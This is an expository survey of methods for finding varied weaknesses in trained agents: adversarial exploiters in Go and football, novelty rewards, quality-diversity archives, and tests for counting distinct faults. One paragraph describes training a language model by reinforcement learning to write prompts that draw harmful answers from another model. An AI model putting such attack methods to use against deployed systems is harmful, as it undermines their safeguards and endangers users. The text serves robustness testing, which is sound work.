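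A new reward may also have no effect if one exploit is easy enough. Song and colleagues trained a sequence of football teams, each against a mixture of its predecessors and the built-in team, with a small reward for marking opponents closely. The sixteenth team had learned some defending and lost to the built-in team. The seventeenth stopped defending, went back to charging forward and won. Teams in such runs kept playing this way whatever the extra rewards were, so Song and colleagues removed the built-in team from the pool of opponents. A tester cannot remove the target agent, so if the target has the glaring weakness, she has to stop the exploit instead.

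### Blocking a known exploit

Blocking a known exploit removes the easiest way to win, so the next exploiter has to learn another. One method is to add a fixed rule to the target agent. For example, a rule that stopped KataGo from passing too early led Wang and colleagues to the cyclic attack. A second method is to harden the target agent. A third leaves the target agent alone and changes the exploiter's reward so that wins by the known exploit count as losses. Tseng and colleagues used this method to stop an exploiter from stalling.

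Rules and penalties take little compute, but someone has to understand the exploit well enough to describe it. Hardening needs only the exploiter as a training opponent, but the target agent then needs more training. All three ways of blocking an exploit take time because each new run must wait for the previous one to finish, whereas runs with different seeds can train in parallel.

If a block is too narrow, the next exploiter finds a variation of the same attack, as happened in the nine rounds of attack and repair in Go, where every exploiter used some form of the cyclic attack. A block can also be too broad. For example, a tester who counts every game that reaches the move limit as a loss for the exploiter may never discover that the target agent plays badly in long games.

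Hardening also changes the target agent, so the new exploiter may use a fault that the extra training introduced. Its wins would then give no lower bound on the exploitability of the original agent. Researchers can check for this by playing the new exploiter against the original agent. The cyclic exploiter also beat the original agent, as did the blockers that learned to trip the retrained runner. Adding a penalty to the exploiter's reward instead avoids the problem, since the target agent stays the same.

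### Rewarding novelty

Novelty pressure does something similar without requiring anyone to describe the known exploits. Suppose that a researcher has already trained exploiters e₁ to eₖ against target agent t. The next exploiter e then maximises

u(e, t) + λ × D(e; e₁, …, eₖ),

where u(e, t) is its expected score against the target agent, D is its distance from the earlier exploiters (for instance from the nearest one), and λ sets how much that distance is worth.

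The difficulty lies in choosing λ. The table gives an invented example with four lines of play, using win rates as scores.

| Line of play | Win rate | Distance | Total, λ = 0.2 | Total, λ = 0.4 | Total, λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known exploit | 0.90 | 0 | **0.90** | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Slight variation on it | 0.87 | 0.1 | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.97 |
| Different exploit | 0.60 | 1 | 0.80 | **1.00** | 1.60 |
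| Aimless play | 0.05 | 2 | 0.45 | 0.85 | **2.05** |

The exploiter repeats the known exploit if λ is too small, and plays in a new way but loses if λ is too large. Only values between 0.3 and 0.55 lead to the different exploit. The researcher does not know this range before training, and distance has no natural unit that would suggest a good value.

The alternative is to set a minimum score c and

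maximise D(e; e₁, …, eₖ) subject to u(e, t) ≥ c.

With a minimum win rate of 50%, the exploiter in the example chooses the different exploit, and multiplying all the distances by ten would not change this choice. With a minimum of 80%, it would choose the slight variation and miss the different exploit. In a game where neither side has an advantage, anything above 50% is a sensible minimum. However, the constraint does not help an untrained exploiter start winning.

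### Distance in play and distance in results

Both versions need a definition of distance. One option is to compare how the exploiters play, using either the positions they reach or the probabilities they give to each action in the same position. The training games already contain this information, so collecting it takes little extra work. But many differences in play have nothing to do with winning. Two sumo wrestlers that kneel in the ring, one waving its left arm and the other its right, differ in many measurements, yet both may win only because the opponent falls over when it tries to tackle them. The researcher therefore has to decide which features of play matter, and may not know.

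The other option is to compare which opponents the exploiters beat. Each exploiter has only one score against a single frozen target agent, so the researcher needs a panel of further opponents, such as earlier and hardened versions of the target. An exploiter's scores against the panel form its result vector. If one exploiter beats versions 1 and 2 but not version 3, and another beats only version 3, they probably rely on different faults, even if their games look similar. A superficial change in behavior, such as waving a different arm, doesn't change the results and so earns no reward.

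Comparing result vectors can also mislead. Two exploiters that beat every member of the panel look identical even if they win in unrelated ways, while two that use the same exploit look different if one is more skilful and so beats more opponents. *AI in Human-computer Gaming* (Yin, Yang and colleagues, 2021) notes that most games mix cyclic relations, as in rock-paper-scissors, with transitive ones, where a player who beats a second player also beats anyone the second one beats. To the extent that a game is transitive, result vectors mostly rank the exploiters by strength. Training also requires many extra games against the panel.

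Researchers sometimes want one number for the variety of a whole population. The average distance between pairs can mislead them. If ten exploiters fall into two groups of five with identical results inside each group, more than half of all pairs are far apart, although there are only two patterns of results. Perez-Nieves, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Modelling Behavioural Diversity for Learning in Open-Ended Games*, use a measure that comes from determinantal point processes, a way of drawing random subsets that favours dissimilar items. It is the expected size of such a subset:

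diversity = Tr(I − (L + I)⁻¹).

L is a square matrix whose entry in row i and column j is the dot product of the result vectors of exploiters i and j. I is the identity matrix, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries.

If two exploiters have identical result vectors of length 1 (unit vectors), every entry of L is 1, so L + I has 2 on the diagonal and 1 elsewhere. Its inverse has 2/3 on the diagonal, and the diversity is (1 − 2/3) + (1 − 2/3) ≈ 0.67. If the two unit vectors are orthogonal (their dot product is 0), L equals I. The inverse of L + I then has 1/2 on the diagonal, and the diversity is 1/2 + 1/2 = 1.

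The difference grows with the size of the population. Ten identical exploiters score 0.91 and ten mutually orthogonal ones score 5. The two groups of five score 1.67, much closer to the first score than to the second.

This measure needs care as a training reward. Unless the vectors all have the same length, exploiters can raise the score by winning or losing by more. For example, two orthogonal vectors of length 2 score 1.6. The measure also treats opposite results as identical. If wins count as +1 and losses as −1, an exploiter that beats the whole panel and one that loses to the whole panel together score 0.67 after their vectors are scaled to length 1, the same as two identical exploiters. A panel of three opponents also allows at most three mutually orthogonal vectors, however many kinds of exploit there are.

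### Bonuses for exploring

Zheng, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *Toward Evaluating Robustness of Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Policy*, tested four exploration bonuses in a method called IMAP. The state-coverage bonus rewards an exploiter for spreading its current games evenly over many positions. The policy-coverage bonus rewards it for reaching positions that are rare in all its games so far. The risk bonus rewards it for drawing the target agent toward a state the researchers chose as bad for the target, in practice the target's starting position. The divergence bonus rewards it for choosing actions unlike those of its earlier versions. The method estimates how rare a position is from its distance to similar positions on record.

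These bonuses are meant to stop a run from settling too early on a poor exploit. They compare an exploiter with its own current and past play, not with other exploiters, so they do not guarantee that two runs will differ. To make runs more likely to differ, a researcher could add the games of earlier exploiters to the record of visited positions. The policy-coverage bonus would then push the new exploiter away from those positions.

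Zheng and colleagues also worried that a bonus could distract the exploiter from winning, so they added a constraint that no update should lower the exploiter's score. In practice, they used a weight on the bonus that starts at 1 and shrinks when the exploiter's score drops.

In You Shall Not Pass, the race in which Gleave and colleagues' blocker won by lying down, the policy coverage bonus with the adjustable weight raised the exploiter's win rate from 59.64% to 83.91%. The exploiter trained without the bonus collapsed on the ground, while the one trained with it learned to move into the runner's path and bring it down. In a penalty shootout, the bonus raised the goalkeeper's win rate from 47.02% to 56.96%.

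The gain in the race is uncertain. The 83.91% improves on Zheng and colleagues' rerun of the older method, but Gleave and colleagues originally reported 86% for the best of their five exploiters, which were trained without any bonus. The different way of winning is more relevant here because it suggests that the bonus can lead training to another exploit even if it does not raise the lower bound.

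The race result is also a hint about where novelty is useful. The bonus has one part for novelty in the exploiter's own states and another for novelty in the target agent's, and the balance between them is adjustable. According to the paper's formula, the win rate fell back to 60% when all the weight was on the exploiter's states, and stayed high when half or all of it was on the target agent's. The paper's commentary instead attributes the benefit to the exploiter's part, which does not fit the formula. If the formula is right, pushing the target agent into unfamiliar situations helps more than having the exploiter move in unfamiliar ways.

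Most of Zheng and colleagues' experiments use single-player tasks, where the attacker slightly distorts what the target agent observes. The table shows the target's average reward in four of nine tasks that give reward only for completion. A lower reward means a stronger attack. Without an attack, the target earns between 0.91 and 0.99.

| Task | No bonus | Policy coverage | Risk | Best bonus with adjustable weight |
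|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid standing up | 0.88 | 0.23 | 0.99 | 0.36 |
| Two-legged walker | 0.85 | 0.63 | −0.04 | 0.80 |
| Half-cheetah running | 0.30 | 0.04 | 0.98 | 0.06 |
| Four-legged robot in four rooms | 0.34 | 0.40 | 0.74 | 0.22 |
| Average of all nine tasks | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.56 | 0.21 |

A bonus can make a nearly harmless attacker very effective or ruin one that would have done well without it, depending on whether the bonus suits the task. The risk bonus works very well against the walker, which falls easily, but is useless against the half-cheetah. Zheng and colleagues report that IMAP beats the method without a bonus on all nine tasks, but they compare the best of several IMAP attackers with a single attacker trained without a bonus. The policy coverage bonus alone did better than no bonus on five tasks and worse on four.

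The adjustable weight did not always help either. It made the risk bonus effective in the four-room task, where the target agent's reward fell from 0.74 to 0.22. But it weakened the attack on the walker. The risk bonus with a fixed weight had cut the walker's reward to −0.04, while none of the bonuses got it below 0.80 with the adjustable weight. Perhaps the attacker had to score lower for a while before it found the stronger attack, and the constraint discouraged this.

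Some evidence also suggests that different bonuses lead to different weaknesses. Zheng and colleagues attacked two simulated robots that other researchers had trained with the same defence. Against the four-legged robot, the risk bonus cut the reward from 5,359 to 2,611, while the other three bonuses left it above 3,100. Against the two-legged robot, policy coverage worked best, cutting the reward from 3,842 to 2,868, while the risk bonus cut it only to 3,620. The rewards varied widely from game to game, and differences in damage are only indirect evidence of different weaknesses. Still, a tester who had tried only one bonus would have underestimated how vulnerable one of these robots was. Zheng and colleagues recommend starting with policy coverage and then trying the others separately, since a combination may pull the attacker in conflicting directions.

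Researchers who test language models face the same problem when they use reinforcement learning to train one model to write prompts that draw harmful answers from another. If they reward only success, the attacking model tends to produce many versions of one successful prompt, so they also reward prompts that differ from earlier ones in wording or meaning. *Active Attacks* (Yun and colleagues, 2025) reports that even methods designed for diversity often settle on a few kinds of prompt. Its remedy, which resembles blocking in games, is to regularly retrain the target model to resist the prompts found so far. Those prompts then earn less reward, and the attacking model moves on to others.

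### Being different by playing badly

Training that rewards different results can go wrong in another way, which is easiest to see in cooperative games, where the players share one score. A method called adversarial diversity trains several pairs of players to score well with their own partners and badly with players from other pairs. The researchers hope that if two successful pairs cannot work together, they must have found different solutions.

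There is an easier way to score badly with strangers, which is to refuse to cooperate. Lauffer, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient*, call this self-sabotage. They give an example in which player X chooses A or B, player Y chooses C, D or E, and both receive the same payoff:

| | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 1 | 0.9 | 0 |
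| **B** | 0 | −1 | 1 |

The two good solutions are for X to play A and Y to play C, or for X to play B and Y to play E. Each pair scores 1 when its own players play together, and mixing the pairs gives 0. If the first pair's Y player switches from C to D, the pair's own score falls only from 1 to 0.9, but the Y player's score with the other pair's X player falls from 0 to −1. Adversarial diversity rewards this switch, although D is worse than C whatever X does.

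The same thing happened in Overcooked, a game in which two cooks prepare soup together. In a small kitchen, cooks trained with adversarial diversity scored 240 with their own partners and 1.25 with others. They scored so low with others because they stood in front of the plate dispenser to stop unfamiliar partners from serving any soup, so the gap was not a sign of great variety.

Lauffer and colleagues solve this by allowing only rational policies, meaning those that are a best response to at least one possible partner. This rules out D in the example, because C is always better. They train each agent with an extra partner called a manipulator. The agent learns mainly to score well with its manipulator, while the manipulator learns to play so that the agent, by adapting to it, does badly with the other agents. After training, they discard the manipulators. In the small kitchen, agents trained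 this way scored 240 both with their own partners and with others, so the apparent variety had come entirely from sabotage.

The same method can train exploiters for cooperative games. One frozen cook scored 240 with a copy of itself but only 4.6 with an exploiter trained this way. The cook relied on both players moving clockwise around the kitchen, and the exploiter moved anticlockwise. This is a real weakness because a sensible partner might also move anticlockwise.

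The method is less reliable elsewhere. In a game about collecting coins, its exploiter lowered the frozen agent's score only from 0.98 in training to 0.96. Another exploiter, rewarded for doing well with a second partner and badly with the frozen agent, lowered the frozen agent's score to 0.16. Adversarial diversity roughly doubled the training time in these experiments, and the manipulators then about tripled it. The method also needs large batches of games to learn steadily, and nobody has proved that the resulting policies are always rational.

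In a two-player game with opposed interests, an exploiter that harms the target agent also helps itself. A best response to the target agent is therefore already rational, and requiring rationality changes nothing. Sabotage could still return if training rewards an exploiter for getting different results from other exploiters. An exploiter that can tell its opponents apart could beat the target agent with an old exploit and deliberately lose to some members of the panel, which would make its result vector look new.

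Requiring a minimum score against the target agent would not prevent this. A rationality constraint would not prevent it either, because a best response to the target agent can do anything in positions that the target agent never allows. Researchers can remove the incentive by using the panel only to compare finished exploiters, but then the panel no longer pushes training toward new weaknesses.

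## Can one search build a whole catalogue of weaknesses?

Training exploiters one after another is slow, and each new run needs a way to avoid the exploits already found. Quality-diversity search instead develops many exploits at once. It looks for the strongest exploit of each kind, and the researcher defines the kinds beforehand.

### Filling a table cell by cell

The best-known method of this type is MAP-Elites, which Mouret and Clune (2015) introduced in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*. The researcher first chooses a behaviour descriptor, a few measured features of play such as the length of the game and the number of pieces captured. She divides the range of each feature into intervals. Every combination of intervals is a cell, and the table of all cells is the archive. The search then runs as follows:

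1. The program creates some random solutions, scores them, and puts each one in the cell that matches its descriptor values.
2. It picks one of the stored solutions at random.
3. It makes a copy with small random changes, called a mutation.
4. It tests the copy against the target agent and records the copy's score and descriptor values.
5. It stores the copy if the matching cell is empty or if the copy scores higher than the occupant. Otherwise it discards the copy.
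6. It returns to step 2 until the computing budget runs out.

Suppose the only feature is the length of the game, with cells for short, medium and long games. The archive holds an exploit that wins 70% of medium-length games. A mutation of it produces long games and wins only 10% of them. Ordinary training would discard this mutation, but MAP-Elites stores it because the cell for long games is empty. A later mutation of that weak exploit may win 60% of long games, and neither has to beat the 70% exploit to be stored.

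Unlike novelty rewards, this doesn't require deciding how much winning to give up for a given amount of novelty. But the choice of descriptor and cells matters more. If two unrelated exploits both produce long games, the archive keeps only the stronger one, while a single exploit that works in games of any length can fill all three cells.

Researchers usually describe an archive by its coverage, the share of cells that are filled, and its quality-diversity score, the sum of the scores in all cells. A three-cell archive with scores of 0.7 and 0.6 and one empty cell has a coverage of two thirds and a quality-diversity score of 1.3. Coverage includes cells whose exploiter loses nearly every game, so a tester learns more by counting only the cells that hold a successful exploit.

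Trying solutions at random is simpler but tends to fill few cells. In *Algorithmic Scenario Generation as Quality Diversity Optimization*, Nikolaidis (2024) gives the example of a descriptor that measures the average distance between objects in a scene. If a program places many objects at random, this average is nearly the same every time, and scenes with all the objects close together almost never occur. MAP-Elites can reach such scenes by repeatedly making small changes to scenes it has stored.

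A later version, CMA-ME, learns which directions of mutation improve the archive most. Nikolaidis points out that the search can stall when testers look for failures, because many failures have the same score. Once every cell within reach holds a failure, no further failure counts as an improvement, and the search has no direction to follow. A variant, CMA-MAE, compares each new solution with its cell's threshold, which rises gradually as the cell receives more high-scoring solutions. Rarely visited cells keep low thresholds, which draws the search towards them.

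The number of cells limits how detailed a descriptor can be. With 50 intervals per feature, two features give 2,500 cells and four give 6.25 million, so most archives use two.

### An archive of football positions

In *Multi-Agent Diagnostics for Robustness via Illuminated Diversity*, Samvelyan, Paglieri and colleagues (2024) applied this kind of search to TiZero, an agent that plays Google Research Football. This is the simulator in which Song and colleagues' teams had all settled on one style of play. TiZero had trained for 45 days on a large distributed system and beat earlier agents by a wide margin.

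Their method, MADRID, trains no exploiters. It uses 51 existing opponents, called reference policies. Of these, 48 are copies of TiZero saved during its training, and the other three are the simulator's built-in easy, medium and hard teams. The search varies the starting position, meaning the coordinates of the ball and the 20 outfield players. The descriptor is the ball's location, with the field divided into 160 equal cells. Each reference policy has its own 160 cells, for a total of 8,160.

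The score of a starting position is an estimate of TiZero's regret, which is how much better the best possible policy would do than TiZero in the same seat. Nobody knows the best possible policy, so MADRID substitutes a reference policy r. For target agent t, the estimate is

u(r, t) − u(t, t),

where both games begin from the same position. A goal for the first-named side counts as +1, a goal for the other side as −1, and no goal as 0. Play stops at the first goal or after 128 steps, compared with 3,000 steps in a full game. Because the simulator is partly random, the program repeats the comparison four times and averages the results.

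An estimate of 1 can mean that the reference policy scores where TiZero does not, or that TiZero concedes where the reference policy does not. In one position the estimate reached 1.75 because the reference policy usually scored and TiZero, playing the same side, usually conceded.

Samvelyan and colleagues ran MADRID with three random seeds and compared it with two simpler methods. The random baseline drew new positions each time and kept no archive. Its average regret was slightly below zero, which means TiZero did slightly better than the reference policies on random positions. The targeted baseline kept an archive but filled it with newly drawn positions instead of mutating stored ones. It did about as well as MADRID early on but then fell behind, so mutating stored positions improved the search more than keeping an archive alone. A run of 5,000 iterations took about eight and a half days.

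On around 90% of the positions MADRID found, a nominally weaker reference policy did better than TiZero. The reference policy scored within the 128 steps about 70% of the time, and most of the remaining games had no goals. Both figures may be too high if they come from the same four repetitions used to select each position for the archive, because that selection favours lucky scores.

The researchers then watched games from the highest-scoring positions and named 11 weaknesses. Near the opponent's goal, TiZero passed to players who were clearly offside, shot from narrow angles, shot while sprinting, hesitated before shooting, ignored better-placed teammates and left balls it could have reached first. When defending, it failed to tackle slow-moving opponents and left attackers a clear path to the goal. It also shot into its own goal when under no pressure, ran back and forth aimlessly with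 the ball, and sometimes sent its whole team the wrong way while a lone attacker had the ball.

This list is much longer than any that the exploiter experiments in Go produced. A developer can also replay each position and see what a better policy does there, which makes the faults easier to understand than a single win rate would.

### Positions that may never occur

The number of weaknesses listed depended on people as much as on the search, because the cells record where the ball was, not what TiZero did wrong. TiZero could make the same offside pass from dozens of cells, and two different faults with the ball starting in the same place would compete for one cell. A full archive therefore shows that TiZero goes wrong with the ball in every part of the field, but not how many different mistakes it makes.

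Even the 11 names may describe fewer than 11 faults. Samvelyan and colleagues report that TiZero's players always sprint, and they use this to explain both its failure to stop slow opponents and its missed shots. Training TiZero to slow down might fix both. An archive does not include the further tests needed to decide whether two exploits share a fault.

The scores also do not bound TiZero's exploitability in the full game. MADRID sets the positions of the players and the ball directly, but an opponent who starts from the kick-off has to reach a position through play. Suppose TiZero would lose from a certain position in a game it would otherwise have won. If no opponent can reach that position in more than one game in a thousand, this fault adds at most 0.002 to TiZero's exploitability on the scale from −1 to +1, and it adds nothing if no opponent can reach the position at all.

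Some of the faults, such as the constant sprinting, look like general habits that would worsen TiZero's goal difference in normal games too. An exploiter trained from the kick-off could test this by trying to steer games towards the archive's positions. Searching only positions from recorded games would be a precaution that needs less computation, but it would miss positions that only an unusual opponent creates.

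The choice of reference policies narrows the search too. A mistake raises the score only if some reference policy avoids it, and 48 of the 51 are earlier versions of TiZero. If all 51 share a fault with the final version, the archive shows no regret there. In Go, a similar search with old KataGo networks as the references might well miss the cyclic attack, because they hadn't learned to carry it out in self-play training. An exploiter, by contrast, can learn play that no existing policy shows.

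### Varied landings and similar crashes

The football experiment used only one descriptor, so it cannot show how much the choice of descriptor matters. Mazouni, Spieker and colleagues examined this in *Testing for Fault Diversity in Reinforcement Learning* (2024), using three single-player tasks: landing a spacecraft, walking a two-legged robot over obstacles, and driving a taxi around a grid. They searched for starting conditions in which a trained agent fails, and scored each one by how little reward the agent earned.

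They compared MAP-Elites with random testing, Novelty Search and MDPFuzz. Novelty Search selects only for unfamiliar behaviour, not for score. MDPFuzz, an existing tool for testing such agents, keeps starting conditions that lead to unfamiliar sequences of states. They ran each method for 5,000 tests with each of ten seeds. To compare variety, they sorted all the results into an archive of 50 × 50 cells and counted the cells that contained a failure.

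| Task | Descriptor | Failing tests, MAP-Elites | Failing tests, Novelty Search | Failing tests, MDPFuzz | Cells with a failure, MAP-Elites |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spacecraft | Position and vertical speed at first contact with the ground | up to +206% | up to +152% | about the same | +189% |
| Walker | Distance and body angle, averaged over the run | +30% | +56% | +17% | no clear difference |
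| Taxi | Actions needed to pick up and to drop off the passenger | +12% | −23% | −27% | no clear difference |

All the percentages are relative to random testing. MAP-Elites found more failing tests in every task, but a greater variety of failures only in the spacecraft task. Even there, the number of failing tests and the number of cells with a failure both roughly tripled, so each failure was about as likely to add something new as under random testing.

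Mazouni and colleagues also measured variety by comparing the final states of the failed runs, which gave a different result. For the spacecraft, the final states of failures found by MAP-Elites and Novelty Search were up to 30% closer together than those from random testing. They attribute this to the craft first touching down in many different places and then crashing into the same edge of the landscape. The archive counted these runs as different because its descriptor recorded the first contact; a descriptor based on the crash would have grouped many of them together.

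For the walker, they repeated the search with four pairs of features. Depending on the pair, MAP-Elites found 11.5% to 30% more failing tests than random testing. Novelty Search varied far more, from about 20% fewer failing tests than random testing to 90% more. MAP-Elites is probably steadier because it also uses the score, which does not depend on the features chosen. With every pair, the number of cells with a failure was close to that of random testing, so none of the four made the search clearly better at finding varied failures.

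All these runs were deterministic, meaning the same starting conditions always led to the same result. Most games are not deterministic, so the same solution can land in different cells on different tries.

A well-chosen feature can separate failures by their cause. Nikolaidis describes a robot that works beside a person and has to guess which object the person is reaching for. One feature was how much probability the robot assigned to a wrong guess, so the archive had to include both failures in which the robot guessed wrong and failures in which it guessed correctly. In one failure where it guessed correctly, the placement of the objects forced its arm to its limits. Features such as the distance between the objects would not have separated the two kinds. But the researchers could choose this feature only because they already suspected that wrong guesses mattered.

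### Choosing opponents by results

Descriptors based on results avoid some of this guesswork. *Tournament Informed Adversarial Quality Diversity* (Anne, Turati and colleagues, 2026) tested them in a search that improves both sides of a game in turn. In each round, one side faces 50 fixed opponents, and the search builds a separate archive of 20 cells against each one. Fifty of the resulting 1,000 solutions then become the fixed opponents for the other side. The players are very small neural networks, which makes it practical to mutate their weights directly.

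Within each archive, the descriptor is a numerical summary of a picture of the game, which an image-recognition model produces. The experiment compared four ways of choosing the next 50 opponents:

- Behaviour groups the solutions by the pictures of their games and picks the strongest in each group.
- Random picks any 50.
- Ranking plays every solution against all 50 current opponents and notes which opponents it did best and worst against. It groups solutions with similar orders and picks the strongest in each group.
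- Pareto uses the same games but favours solutions that no other solution matches or beats against every opponent.

Anne and colleagues ran each method 20 times in Pong, a cat-and-mouse chase, and a game in which two pursuers chase two evaders. All methods had the same total of 1.5 million games, so Ranking and Pareto gained no advantage from the extra games they needed. The final solutions from all methods then played one another. The table gives the median win rate of the best solution in each set and the set's coverage, which is the share of 50 groups that the set reached. Each group contains solutions with similar orders of results.

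| Side | Win rate: Ranking | Win rate: Behaviour | Win rate: Random | Coverage: Ranking | Coverage: Behaviour | Coverage: Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong, left | 59.8% | 53.8% | 54.0% | 40% | 54% | 52% |
| Pong, right | 64.1% | 57.5% | 58.3% | 49% | 44% | 46% |
| Cat | 56.7% | 42.0% | 39.5% | 58% | 48% | 55% |
| Mouse | 87.4% | 85.2% | 85.3% | 62% | 47% | 53% |
| Pursuers | 48.0% | 37.5% | 41.5% | 52% | 54% | 55% |
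| Evaders | 91.9% | 90.6% | 89.1% | 55% | 49% | 56% |

Choosing opponents by their results raised the win rate on all six sides but raised coverage on only three. Random choice covered more on the other three. Pareto also had higher win rates than Behaviour and Random on every side, but it covered more than Random only for the cat. The paper's summary that informed choice gives higher quality and diversity is therefore clearly right about quality but only partly right about diversity, at least as measured by coverage.

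Other measures favour Ranking more clearly. One of these, expertise, is based on the best score that any member of a set achieves against each opponent, and is the lowest of those scores. A value above 0.5 means the set contains a winning answer to every opponent. For the pursuers, Ranking had a median of 0.58 and Random 0.49, although Random had higher coverage. A set can evidently spread over more groups and still have no winning answer to some opponent.

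Grouping solutions by pictures did no better than choosing them at random. Anne and colleagues conclude that how a solution looked in one game is little help in predicting how it will do against other opponents. They also counted the fewest opponents needed to beat every member of a set at least once. For a set of 50, the median was never more than three, so even the best sets were much less varied than their size suggests.

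These results concern a search in which both sides keep changing, and do not show what Ranking would find against one frozen target agent.

### Sorting failures by what the agent perceives

A descriptor can also come from inside the target agent. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Red-Teaming of Vision-Language-Action Models via Quality Diversity Environment Generation*, tested three models that control a robot arm from camera images and written instructions. The models succeeded in 96% to 98% of the standard tasks of picking up objects and putting them down. The search varied 25 features of the scene, including the colour of the table and the positions of the objects, camera and lamp.

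The descriptor was the model's embedding of the scene, a list of 1,024 to 4,096 numbers from the last layer of the network before it chooses an action. The researchers reduced each list to the two combinations of entries that vary most between scenes, and divided the resulting plane into 100 × 100 cells. They did not have to guess which features of a scene matter, but the two combinations kept only about half of the variation, so the search cannot separate scenes that differ only in the other half.

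The embedding also comes from the first moment of each attempt, before the arm has moved. If the arm drops a bowl in one scene and knocks over a plate in another, the two scenes still share a cell when their embeddings are similar. The archive therefore sorts scenes by how the model represents them at the start, which may not match how the attempts fail.

The robot tried each scene four times, and its failure rate was the scene's score. If it failed all four times, the score was zero, because the scene might be impossible and the researchers wanted successful attempts for later training. This rule suits their purpose but hides severe weaknesses. If the robot fails a scene 90% of the time, it has a 66% chance of failing all four attempts, which gives the scene a score of zero.

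With 3,200 attempts, or 800 scenes, the search could fill at most 8% of the 10,000 cells, so coverage would not be very informative. Zhao and colleagues instead counted the scenes with both failures and successes, and used a separate vision model to measure how much the images of those scenes differed. For all three models tested, the scenes their search found were more varied than those from a search that only maximised failures. Their search found about the same number of scenes as the other for two of the models and more for the third, which was the hardest to make fail. Sampling scenes evenly over the whole range found 0, 29 and 179 scenes with both outcomes for the three models, because the robot failed every attempt in most of the scenes sampled.

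The researchers also fine-tuned the models on their own successes in the scenes each search had found. Averaged over the standard tasks and three sets of difficult scenes, the three models succeeded 56%, 79% and 81% of the time after training on scenes from the archive, and 46%, 65% and 79% after training on scenes from the search that only maximised failures. This suggests that the archive's scenes varied in ways that helped the models, not just in appearance. The advantage was small for the third model, which did better on new scenes from the failure-maximising search after training on scenes of the same kind (69% against 58%).

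## When do two exploits count as two weaknesses?

The search of football positions ended with 11 named weaknesses, and the nine cyclic exploiters in Go could count as one weakness or nine. Neither number means much without a rule for deciding when two exploits rely on the same fault. *CAFD* (2026), a paper on testing neural networks, warns that two sets of tests can cause the same number of failures while one reveals far more faults. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) compares software testing to counting species in a rainforest, and in testing the number of species depends on the analysis used to identify them.

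To tell whether two exploits use the same weakness, a tester can ask an expert to describe the play, measure the distance between behaviour descriptors, compare the exploits' results against a panel of agents, or repair the target agent and see which exploits stop working. These methods often give different counts of weaknesses.

### An expert's description

An expert who watches the games can often say what the target agent gets wrong and how to avoid it. Tseng and colleagues explain that a person can answer most of the cyclic attacks by capturing the stones inside the ring before the ring is captured. The remedy for the gift attack is not to give the stones away. These remedies have nothing in common, so it is natural to count two weaknesses.

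Researchers can also test a description of a weakness. Tseng and colleagues built a position on a small board in which their transformer-based Go program was about to lose a ring of stones. The program gave the losing side an average win probability of 79.9%. When they swapped one stone to break the ring, its estimate for that side correctly fell to 1.7%. The program therefore misjudged the ring itself rather than crowded boards in general.

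It is hard to decide how much detail the description of a weakness should include. The atari exploiter also captures a ring, so Tseng and colleagues call its attack cyclic. But a person would defend against it differently, by leaving open the gap that the exploiter threatens. Experts could reasonably disagree about whether this is a new weakness, and they couldn't watch all of the thousands of exploits that an automatic search produces.

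### Distance between behaviour descriptors

A program can compare descriptors without anyone watching the games, but it may count cosmetic differences as separate weaknesses. Tseng and colleagues made heat maps of where each cyclic exploiter's rings appeared on the board. They first rotated and reflected the boards so that every ring had its centre in the same part of the board. Without this step, one attack played in different corners could have looked like several. They could do this because the symmetries of a Go board are obvious, but in most games nobody has a complete list of the differences that don't matter.

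Coarse descriptors cause the opposite error. One exploiter trained against version 9, the last of the hardened KataGo versions, made rings whose heat maps closely resemble those of the original cyclic exploiter. Version 9 had learned to beat the original exploiter but usually lost to the new exploiter at 512 visits. A descriptor based on these heat maps could easily merge two exploits that KataGo had to learn to stop separately.

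The tester also has to choose how far apart two exploits must be to count as different. If she makes this distance small enough, every exploiter will count as having found a separate weakness.

### Results against a panel

In *Unifying Behavioral and Response Diversity for Open-ended Learning in Zero-sum Games*, Liu, Jia and colleagues (2021) measure differences in results as well as in behaviour, because a slight change in how an agent plays can make a huge difference to its score.

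An exploiter's low score against an opponent may mean only that the exploiter is not skilful enough to reach a weakness the opponent does have. The gift exploiter won no games against the June 2022 KataGo network, even when KataGo used only 4 visits. But older networks misjudge the same positions as the December 2023 network, and KataGo's developer thinks it more likely that the exploiter is specialised in steering the December 2023 network into those positions than that the older network lacks the weakness.

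The same problem arises with the cyclic attacks. Exploiter 9 and the atari exploiter both trained against version 9. Against the December 2023 network with 256 visits, exploiter 9 won 66% of its games and the atari exploiter won 4%. They may exploit different weaknesses, or one may be a less adaptable version of the other.

A panel of existing agents can distinguish two weaknesses only if at least one of the agents has one weakness but not the other. A developer can create such agents by patching one exploit at a time.

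### The repair test

In the repair test, the developer makes a copy of the target agent for each exploiter and hardens each copy against only its own exploiter. She then plays every exploiter, without further training, against every copy. Two exploits count as one weakness if hardening against either stops both.

The table gives invented win rates for three exploiters trained against the original agent. Suppose the developer decided beforehand that an exploit has stopped working if it wins less than 20% of its games.

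| Target agent | Exploiter A | Exploiter B | Exploiter C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 90% | 85% | 80% |
| Hardened against A | 5% | 10% | 78% |
| Hardened against B | 8% | 4% | 81% |
| Hardened against C | 88% | 84% | 6% |

Hardening against A also stops B, and hardening against B also stops A, so A and B share a weakness. C exploits a different one, because it still works after hardening against either A or B, and hardening against C stops neither of them. The last row also shows that hardening an agent does not by itself stop A or B.

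Now suppose that A still wins 75% of its games against the agent hardened against B, while everything else stays the same. Hardening against A stops B, but the reverse fails. There are several possible reasons:

- A may use a broader fault. If the agent misjudges all rings and B builds only small ones, training against B may teach the agent about small rings only.
- B may need two faults, such as a slow defence and a badly placed goalkeeper, while A needs only the slow defence. Hardening against B may correct the goalkeeper and leave A's attack intact.
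- B may be so fragile that almost any change in the agent's defence upsets it.
- The training against B may have been too short, or may have taught the agent to recognise B's particular games without correcting the fault.

The repair against A stops both exploits in their present form, so the developer should make it first. This doesn't show that the two exploits share a single weakness. Under the two-way rule, she counts two and notes that the repair against A also stops B. She can then repeat the hardening against B with a new seed and more games. If A stops working, she should count one weakness instead. If A keeps winning after several attempts, it probably relies on something that B doesn't need.

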